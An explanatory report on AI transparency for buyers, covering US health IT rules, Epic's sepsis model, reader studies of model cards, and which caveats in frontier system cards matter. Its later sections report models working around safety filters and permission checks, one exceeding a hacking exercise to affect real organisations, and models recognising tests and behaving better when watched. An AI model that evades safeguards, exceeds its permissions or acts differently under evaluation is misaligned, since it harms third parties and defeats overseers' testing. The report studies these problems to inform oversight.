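The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had certified software (ASTP/ONC, 2025), so ONC's rules reach almost all hospitals. In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which revised the requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (ONC, 2024). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the result the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

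Under HTI-1, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must let users see 31 "source attributes". These include who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, known risks, the training data, the validation, and the plan for updating it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025. In passages that the California Department of Justice quotes, the office argued that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes. It said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them. It also said the expected savings had not appeared, that technology companies outside the certification programme faced no such duty, and that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

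The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it went ahead with its proposed AI changes. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule ends the requirement that developers display the attributes, keep them current and manage the associated risks. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by GAO, Congress's watchdog. The requirement is therefore still law for another three weeks.

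Most commenters opposed the AI proposal. The American Hospital Association was among them, TechTarget reported, although it supported ONC's aim of removing duplicate requirements. Companies that make health record software were happier with the rule as a whole, and their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, picks out the best objection from the comments, which is that the label's main readers were always the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who need it before the tool goes live, rather than clinicians on a night shift. If so, ONC's point about doctors is true but largely irrelevant. A committee might consult the attributes once, in a file from the vendor, and leave no trace in the record software.

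The objectors' evidence is not strong either. California cites hospitals that want more information and a CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency important. Neither shows that a committee rejected a product or restricted its use because of something in the 31 attributes. After less than two years it may have been too early to tell, and ONC could have asked hospitals before it decided.

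ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A hospital that still wants the 31 facts about such a tool will have to demand them in its purchase contract, and again with each update. A large network can probably get them, but a small rural hospital buying from a dominant supplier has much less bargaining power.

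### When the vendor's figures did not hold up

Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, included a sepsis warning score in its product, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the score. Epic's documentation listed its accuracy as 0.76 to 0.83, measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

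In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, it went off in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The alarm missed 1,709 of the hospital's 2,552 sepsis cases, about two thirds.

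Much of the gap seems to come from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic defined the start of sepsis partly by when clinicians began to treat it. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and counted only scores from before the sepsis began. When they also included scores from the first three hours afterwards, their figure rose to 0.80, well within Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic's figure was not necessarily false, but it included credit for identifying patients whom doctors may already have been treating. Few committee members would have guessed that from the range alone. The model facts label has one line for the exact outcome and another for the time of prediction, and asking about both would have directed a committee to the likely source of the gap.

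Epic replied that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model as a hospital needs to before using it, and pointed to better results elsewhere. Michigan is only one hospital, and the model may well have done better at others. But by saying that the model needed tuning, Epic also conceded that the published figure did not describe how it would perform on a hospital's first day of use. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

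### How many hospitals run their own tests

Many hospitals don't repeat what Michigan did. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues report that 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used AI or other predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their record-software supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test.

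The health department's own data brief on the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI by 2024. Of those hospitals, roughly four in five said they evaluated it for accuracy and about three quarters for bias. Hospitals were describing their own conduct in both years, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a discussion of the vendor's figures, so progress may be slower than it looks.

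The Black Book survey gives some reason for doubt. Only 22% of respondents said they could produce a complete audit trail of their AI within 30 days (34% at large medical centres and 15% at small hospitals), and 29% had policies in force for inventorying and approving models. The samples differ, and a hospital can test a model well and still keep poor records. But a hospital that cannot identify which version of a model it is running will struggle to show that last year's test still applies.

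Local checks for bias also need to cover what staff do with a prediction. The University of California, San Francisco, had an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book two people into the same slot. According to the California Department of Justice, clinics double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often than others. A vendor's accuracy figure would not have shown this, because the harm came from the booking policy.

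### An example: a note-writing tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a small company offers a hospital a tool that listens to a consultation, drafts the doctor's note and suggests next steps. The tool runs on a large laboratory's frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists such listening tools as outside FDA regulation. On the council's risk scale, the note-writing is probably medium risk, since a doctor should review every draft. The suggestions could raise the tool to high risk, depending on how much doctors rely on them.

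The committee has the laboratory's system card, the company's model card and a list of questions.

| Question | Laboratory's system card | Product vendor | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the underlying model answer medical questions well? | Yes, on a benchmark | Perhaps | On the hospital's own cases |
| Can hidden text in a referral letter hijack it? | For the model alone | For the finished product | IT staff can try it |
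| Which model and version does the product use? | No | Yes | No |
| Who keeps the recordings, and does anyone train on them? | No | Yes, in the contract | No |
| How often does a note omit or invent something? | No | At other hospitals | Yes |
| Does it cope with interpreters and strong accents? | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Do doctors catch its mistakes? | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The system card is most useful on the first question. OpenAI's cards report results on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations about health that the company released in 2025. For these conversations, 262 doctors wrote marking criteria, such as telling a patient with certain symptoms to seek emergency care. A second AI model awards points for each criterion that an answer meets. A high score is good evidence that the model has wide medical knowledge and is usually cautious when it should be.

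But the test uses typed conversations and mostly measures how well a model answers people's questions. The note-writing tool has to record what patients say, and a model that knows a lot about warfarin can still list it as a current medicine after a patient says she stopped taking it in March. The committee should give the score some weight for the suggestions and very little for the notes. It should also check whether the laboratory has since corrected the score, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

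Committees also need to read the developer's safeguard tests with care. Some models have filters that block requests about dangerous biology, and these might interfere with a consultation about an unusual infection. The card may include the model's overall rate of refusing harmless requests, but an infectious disease clinic would have to test the model on its own cases to see how often it refuses them.

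Only the vendor can tell the committee how the product is put together. A separate program may turn speech into text, in which case some errors happen before the frontier model receives anything. The vendor has also written standing instructions for the model, and may have added filters or a library of guidelines. The committee needs to know whether the vendor tested the complete product, on which version of the model, and how much notice it will give before switching to another. An answer that only repeats the laboratory's benchmark score suggests that the vendor has done no testing of its own.

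If the vendor offers an error rate, the committee should ask how many notes it is based on. The California Department of Justice mentions a healthcare AI developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. The developer, Pieces Technologies, sells software that summarises patients' records and had advertised fewer than one severe hallucination (invented content) per 100,000 summaries. The attorney general said in 2024 that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and the company denied breaking the law.

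A committee can roughly check a vendor's claim about rare errors without statistical training. If reviewers examine *n* summaries and find no errors of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, a vendor would therefore need about 300,000 carefully checked summaries with no severe hallucinations.

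A local test has the same statistical limits. Suppose two clinicians compare 100 drafts with the recordings and find no serious mistakes. The true rate could still be around 3%, which would mean 30 notes with serious mistakes a day in a hospital with 1,000 daily consultations. If only 20 of the recordings involved an interpreter, the rate for those patients could be as high as 14%. The committee may still reasonably go ahead, since doctors' own notes contain mistakes too, and the reviewers could mark some of those for comparison. But it should approve only a limited trial, keep counting mistakes, and include more of the patients it is least sure about.

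The trial can also answer the last question in the table. The hospital could record how much doctors change each draft and how long they spend on it, and check a sample of the notes they signed without changes. Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment in advance, shows how useful such records can be. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Anyone relying on the AI's answers alone would have had a very wrong idea of what patients were entitled to. This doesn't prove that the AI was malfunctioning, because a cautious system may be meant to send doubtful cases to people.

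Local test results go out of date when the vendor changes the product's underlying model. The laboratory will publish a new system card, probably with a better health score, and the vendor may present the change as a routine improvement. The hospital's 100 drafts came from the old model, so the committee would need to repeat at least part of the test. It can do that in time only if the contract requires the vendor to announce the change beforehand.

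## What have tests of non-specialist readers found?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well company directors, hospital committees or procurement officers understand a frontier system card. Researchers have tested other readers on much shorter documents. The results suggest that people without specialist training often misread even a short technical card and understand a plainer one better. There is much less evidence that a plainer card helps them make better decisions.

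It is easy to read too much into these studies because they measure four different outcomes: whether readers like a format, feel informed, answer questions about the content correctly, and make better decisions. A hospital pharmacist could like a well-designed card and feel informed by it, yet wrongly believe that the developer had tested the product with its filters on. Another pharmacist could answer every question correctly and still approve the wrong product.

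### Liking a card and feeling informed

In 2022 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, asked eight people to compare three model card designs. The group included a technology lawyer, an executive assistant and two machine-learning engineers. According to its *User Studies*, respondents found an existing card concise and readable, but most found an interactive one by the researcher Nazneen Rajani overwhelming.

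Rajani also co-wrote a study from the same year that found the opposite. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed 20 analysts a standard card and then an interactive one with charts, warnings and a box for trying out sentences. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand. But Crisan's team had designed that card, demonstrated it to the participants and always showed it second, when the participants already knew something about the model. The alternatives also differed, since Hugging Face's respondents had a concise card and Crisan's had the standard one, which many of them had just struggled with. How much people like a format seems to depend heavily on what they saw before it.

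Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues tested longer and shorter model cards on non-experts in 2023. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that those readers found the longer versions less understandable, but that the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Both results are readers' impressions, and people may misjudge how well they have understood something. If the effect on trust is real, a supplier might gain a little from publishing a longer version, even though readers find it harder to understand.

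*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that gathers published AI test results and presents them differently to researchers and lay readers. The research view lists missing test settings, while the lay view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who mostly liked the tool, and one said the time it saved was "huge". All those in policy roles said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time. The researchers still plan to test the tool's usability systematically, so nobody knows yet whether a lay reader understands the sentence about prompting or can tell whether the missing information matters.

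### Answering correctly

The standard card in Crisan's study described a model that labels text as positive or negative in tone. The analysts explored the card while thinking aloud, and almost half could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some way but didn't know what kind of answer it gave. Another mistook the training data for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident.

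None of the participants in Crisan and colleagues' study had formal training in machine learning, statistics or computer science, but they were not complete beginners. All used machine-learning models at work, and a few had job titles such as data scientist or machine-learning developer. The researchers saw no large difference between the ten who regularly wrote code and the ten who rarely or never did.

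Readers were confused partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version. Readers of system cards have the same problem when the reasons for a rating are in a separate risk report. Vocabulary also caused confusion, and a reader who takes a word in the wrong sense has no reason to look it up. One analyst described reading "bias" as a technical fault, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, with no connection to discrimination.

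The interactive card helped the analysts say what the model was for, but Crisan and colleagues report no comparable score for that card, and the analysts had already seen the standard one. The test was also very basic, because nobody asked the analysts whether a result applied to their own use or how much a stated limitation should worry them.

### Arguing well and deciding well

Bogucka and colleagues ran the largest experiment on a complete document. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. Everyone read about two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. They were given a one-page card of risks, benefits and protections for one system and a longer report with the same content for the other. After reading each document, they wrote a short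 email recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

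Members of the public with the card scored higher than developers or compliance experts with the report. That comparison is rough because the groups had slightly different tasks, but within each group, readers with the card scored much higher than those with the report. Most readers also preferred the card (70% of the public, 58% of developers and 58% of compliance experts).

The scores measure the quality of an argument. An email earned top marks by being specific, making a clear recommendation and covering subjects such as risks, data, benefits and protections. The card sets out those subjects under headings, so it may have worked partly as a checklist for the email. Writers could earn full marks whether they recommended a system or opposed it, and factual accuracy was not one of the five criteria. Better-argued papers would help a board, though a director could still argue well for a bad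 purchase.

To measure how well people decide, researchers need a task in which one choice is known to be better. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) paid 330 people recruited online to make 30 judgements each, on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each judgement, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label. The label was truthful but incomplete, since a third of the bad systems had high stated accuracy but poor underlying data.

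| Bad systems among the ten | Choices of a bad system, no label | Choices of a bad system, accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The percentages cover only the judgements that people handed to an AI. With three or six bad systems in the pool, the label clearly improved people's choices and their earnings. With nine, it had little effect on either. In that pool, only four of the ten systems had a high accuracy label and three of those were bad, so someone who followed the label would usually have chosen a bad one. Epic's published accuracy for its sepsis score was incomplete in a similar way.

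The label had no clear effect on how often people used AI at all. A further group of 30 saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the one good system in a pool of ten with certainty. They still handed only 58% of their judgements to AI, although few of them could have matched a system that was right nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this. Better information may therefore help a buyer choose between products without correcting a misjudgement about whether to use AI.

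This is good evidence about simple labels, but real products are rarely so clearly good or bad. A system that answers 15% of yes-or-no questions correctly does much worse than a coin toss. The participants also had one or two ratings to consider, while Anthropic's September card is 212 pages long.

### How far the results carry over

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, came closest to studying real buyers. They interviewed ten public-sector staff and nine vendors about the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to fill in. They scored 39 completed forms themselves, partly because procurement staff may lack the technical knowledge to judge vendors' claims. The study therefore shows what buyers receive and what they want from the form, but not how well they understand it.

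Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results, so readers could not have learned from them how well the product worked. One city finance specialist had little interest in technical detail and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" System cards contain plenty of results, but few answer that question.

Many intelligent readers fail to understand technical documents, and this is probably the finding that applies best to directors and officials. If people who work with data could not work out a model's purpose from a short card, a hospital trustee is unlikely to follow an unexplained comparison of CB-1 with CB-2. Some directors and officials will read more carefully than people paid a few pounds for an online task, because they have more at stake, but extra care does not help much when a familiar-looking word means something else.

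The benefit of a short card is less certain to carry over to system cards. Bogucka's report had the same content as the card, so readers of the card lost explanation but no important facts. Cutting a full system card to one page would remove important facts, including most of the qualifications, and the result may mislead the readers who find it clearest.

Directors would also make different mistakes. Most know roughly what Claude or ChatGPT does, so few would make the basic error that Crisan's analysts made. They are more likely to misjudge what a conclusion covers, for example by taking a low risk of catastrophe as a sign that the product is reliable. None of these studies tested for that mistake. Researchers have tested readers more strictly on risk words, drug information and investment documents, but those readers were not judging AI.

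Committees also differ from the readers in every test described here, who read alone. Committee members talk to each other, so an informed member can correct the rest or a confident one can mislead them.

### The missing experiment

In an *npj Digital Medicine* article on health AI, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues call for user testing to improve model cards and similar labels. A useful test of system cards would recruit directors, hospital committee members and procurement officers, and give each a proposal to buy an AI product. One group would get no card, a second the full system card, a third only the card's executive summary, and a fourth a two-page plain-language summary.

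The difficult part is ensuring that the test has a right answer. The researchers could write two versions of a card for an invented laboratory, differing in one decisive fact. In the first, the laboratory tested the same model and filters that the hospital would be buying. In the second, it tested the model with a filter that the hospital's version lacks. Independent specialists would agree beforehand that the hospital should approve a trial in the first case and send the proposal back in the second. Half of each group would get each version.

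This design includes both a flawed product and a sound one, so readers can't score well just by being cautious. Someone who rejects both is right only about the flawed one. The group with no card can't tell the two apart, so it should be right about half the time. Comparing the other groups' scores with that baseline would show how much each document adds.

| Outcome | Who has measured it | How the experiment would measure it |
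|---|---|---|
| Liking the format | Hugging Face, Crisan and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues, Bogucka and colleagues | A rating of the document |
| Feeling informed | Bracamonte and colleagues | Confidence in each answer, as a percentage |
| Answering correctly | Crisan and colleagues, on one basic point | Questions about what the developer tested and what the results cover |
| Deciding better | Erlei and colleagues, with simple labels | Approving the sound product and sending back the flawed one |

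Asking participants how confident they are in their answers would identify the most worrying readers, those who are sure but wrong. The researchers should also let participants send questions to the vendor, and count how many ask about the missing filter. Buyers often have trouble questioning vendors. In Nari Johnson and colleagues' interviews with US city employees, reported again in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), staff in cities without AI standards were often uncertain "what questions to ask". One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers.

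A second stage could test committees. In one of those cities, staff score each bid separately and then meet to choose three finalists. Researchers could copy that procedure and compare the members' separate decisions with the joint one to see whether discussion removes or spreads mistakes. Crisan, Reuel and Bogucka and their colleagues all evaluated their own formats, so people who had no part in designing the documents should do the scoring.

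The main obstacle is recruitment. Suppose each person judges one proposal, and a good summary raises correct decisions from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 93 people in each group, or roughly 370 in all. Testing directors, hospital committees and procurement officers separately would take about 1,100. The second stage would need far more people, because each committee would count as a single decision. Procurement officers are probably the easiest to start with, since the coalition behind the FactSheet has more than 600 public-sector members and has already worked with Kuehnert's team.

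## Which caveats in a system card change its conclusion?

System cards contain many caveats, and a busy reader can safely skip most of them. Eight kinds matter to a buyer because they can make a reassuring result uninformative or an alarming one irrelevant to the product on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI stated most of these eight kinds in the cards they published between September and November 2026, often within the first few pages.

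### The tested version is not the one on sale

In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests "at the lowest rate" of the models tested as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic ran those tests "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", so the product customers use should refuse more often than the result suggests. A director who missed this caveat might think the company was selling its least safe product yet. To judge the product, the director still needs the refusal rate with those safeguards on.

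The mistake can also make a product look safer than it is. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt helped the model handle harmful requests better. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user types anything. An earlier model, Opus 5, also did better on claude.ai than it did through the API without a system prompt. Other companies use the API to build the model into their own products. A hospital that buys a note-writing tool from a small vendor gets the vendor's system prompt, so it can't count on the claude.ai result.

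Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers, so the settings used in testing also matter. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, where most use happens, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a buyer who plans to run the model at the highest setting has no safety results for it.

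Finally, outside testers may see an unfinished model. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations September 23. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the finished model came out on November 9, almost seven weeks later.

| Test | Version tested | Likely mistake about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, malicious requests to an agent | No production filters | It looks less safe than it is |
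| Opus 5.5, running an influence campaign | Variant with reduced safety training | It looks more willing to help than it is |
| Mythos 5.1, harmful requests on claude.ai | Anthropic's safety instructions added | Another vendor's product looks safer than it may be |
| GPT-5.6, August safety tests | Lowest reasoning setting | The scores seem to cover every setting |
| Mythos 5.2, METR's research tests | Early version | The final model's ability may look too low |

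Anthropic labels its tests well and says in the Fable 5.1 card that it tested the final version unless it specifies otherwise. Someone who applies a Mythos score to Fable has missed a clear label. The description of Mythos is less clear. On page 2 Anthropic calls it the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards", but on page 12 it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". A drug company with approved access should ask which description fits its account.

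### A danger the developer could not rule out

Anthropic writes, "We treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities," referring to the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. "Treat" here means that Anthropic applied the safeguards it would use if the model had crossed the threshold, because it was not confident enough that the model falls short of it. A reader could easily conclude instead that somebody had shown the model helping a novice make such a weapon. In July, OpenAI likewise said it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and cybersecurity.

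Companies are not consistent about this wording. In September, three weeks before the Opus card, Anthropic wrote in the summary of the Fable 5.1 card that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", although its fuller conclusion was only that the model may have them. Readers could reasonably have misunderstood that summary. Anthropic later found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry, so the change from "has" to "treat as having" is not evidence that the newer model is safer.

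In cybersecurity, testers did observe the ability. According to The Next Web (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive computer skills, and found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during testing. OpenAI rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and self-improvement. Side by side, the three ratings look like findings of the same kind, and a buyer has to read further to learn whether OpenAI observed each ability or assumed it as a precaution. The contents page of the GPT-6.2 card helps, because OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments".

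Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often mixed. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which specialists used Mythos 5.2. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". A reader who saw only the first two findings could conclude that the model had crossed the next threshold, CB-2, while one who saw only the last two could conclude that it was harmless. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed.

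For most buyers, a precautionary rating means that the product blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity, and it warns that the model's filters will still block some harmless requests, although less often than Fable 5's did at launch. A city's IT security team should test the model with a week of its ordinary questions before the city signs a contract.

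### "We have not found evidence"

Anthropic also writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, such as disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Anthropic's statement means only that it knows of nobody who has yet found a jailbreak of the worst kind, but a hurried reader may conclude that nobody can jailbreak the model. Testers may have found milder jailbreaks, and the strength of the statement depends on how thorough the search was.

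For ordinary failures, the 3/*n* rule shows how much a clean test can prove, and it follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

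After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

| Trials with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
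| 54,000 | 0.0056% | 56 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Two rows in the table match the sizes of real tests. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which looks for misconduct in simulated situations, has roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI simulated about 54,000 coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Neither company reported a clean run, so the table shows only the best result that tests of this size could give.

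Even a very low measured rate can mean many cases when a model is used heavily. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). In a million completions, that could be up to 100 cases, plus any the monitor missed.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 situations, the 300 results may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises back towards 10%. If all the trials are in English and half the buyer's customers write in Spanish, the limit is weak evidence of how the system will perform for those customers.

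Attackers deliberately break both assumptions. They change the wording after each refusal, keep what works and pass it on, so their requests aren't a random sample. If 1% of attempts succeed, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. They can then repeat the successful method, which may work nearly every time. A percentage from a routine test is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. A buyer learns more by asking how many skilled people tried to break the safeguards, for how long and with what access.

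Small tests can also miss common problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of missing the problem.

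### The model may have recognised the test

In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes these figures from the card and explains the scoring. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a second AI model, the judge, scores it. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the judge linked the awareness to a particular choice or action.

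The 43% is the share of tests in which the model recognises that it is being tested and, in Anthropic's definition, "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". The share of tests it recognised could be higher, because recognition with no visible effect scores 5 or less and so isn't counted. The 43% is not a rate of misbehaviour, and it doesn't describe customers' requests.

According to the post, confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was. Its more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

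To see why the second complaint matters, suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misconduct in 10, or 1%, and finds that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 430 others, or 43%. If, without that awareness, the model would have misbehaved in those 430 at the same rate as in the other 570, the real rate is 10 out of 570, or about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved in all 430, the real rate is 44%. If the awareness affected only harmless choices, the rate is still 1%. A board would respond very differently to these rates, but it can't tell from the 43% figure which one is right.

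Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to measure the effect, with conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results suggest that a test could make Fable 5.2 look better than it is. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used a prompt change chosen for being likely to show an effect.

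*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured had opposite effects.

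The two studies may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured. Either way, a buyer can't simply lower every safety score by a fixed amount.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the LessWrong criticism. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) came out the next day, but it gives general advice on designing and reporting tests. OpenAI at least acknowledges the problem in the opening pages of the GPT-6 Astra card, which refer readers to "limitations introduced by evaluation awareness", so a committee that treats the alignment scores as a prediction of everyday behavior has ignored a plain warning. A trial on the buyer's own work is a useful check, partly because the tasks are real and look real.

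### A test that nearly every model passes

Researchers call a test "saturated" when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart, just as a thermometer that stops at 40°C gives the same reading for patients at 40°C and 42°C.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, in which a model plans and runs a simulated covert operation to sway opinion, seems to have reached this point. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range associated with Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because it judged the test too weak to settle the question: the test appeared saturated, and the people being manipulated were simulated. A reader skimming the summary could take "inconclusive" to mean that nothing worrying turned up, even though the score was in the worrying range.

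Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that on its influence campaign evaluation, a similar version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. If this was the same test, a slight difference near the top of the scale is weak evidence that one model is less dangerous than the other.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a much more capable successor can't score higher, so a director who sees 100% in two consecutive cards could wrongly conclude that the danger has stopped growing.

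Saturation is less alarming in a test of good conduct, but it makes the test useless for choosing a supplier. Suppose five bidders' models each refuse 98 or 99 out of 100 plainly harmful requests. A difference of one request could easily be chance, so a procurement officer who awards extra marks for it is rewarding luck. It would be fairer to pass all five and rank them on a test where their results differ clearly, preferably one built from the office's own cases.

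### "Comparable" to what?

On standard tests of harmful requests, users' wellbeing and bias, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5". This means that little changed, which reassures only someone who already knows how Opus 5 performed and was content with it. Many readers will instead take it to mean that the model is safe. In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

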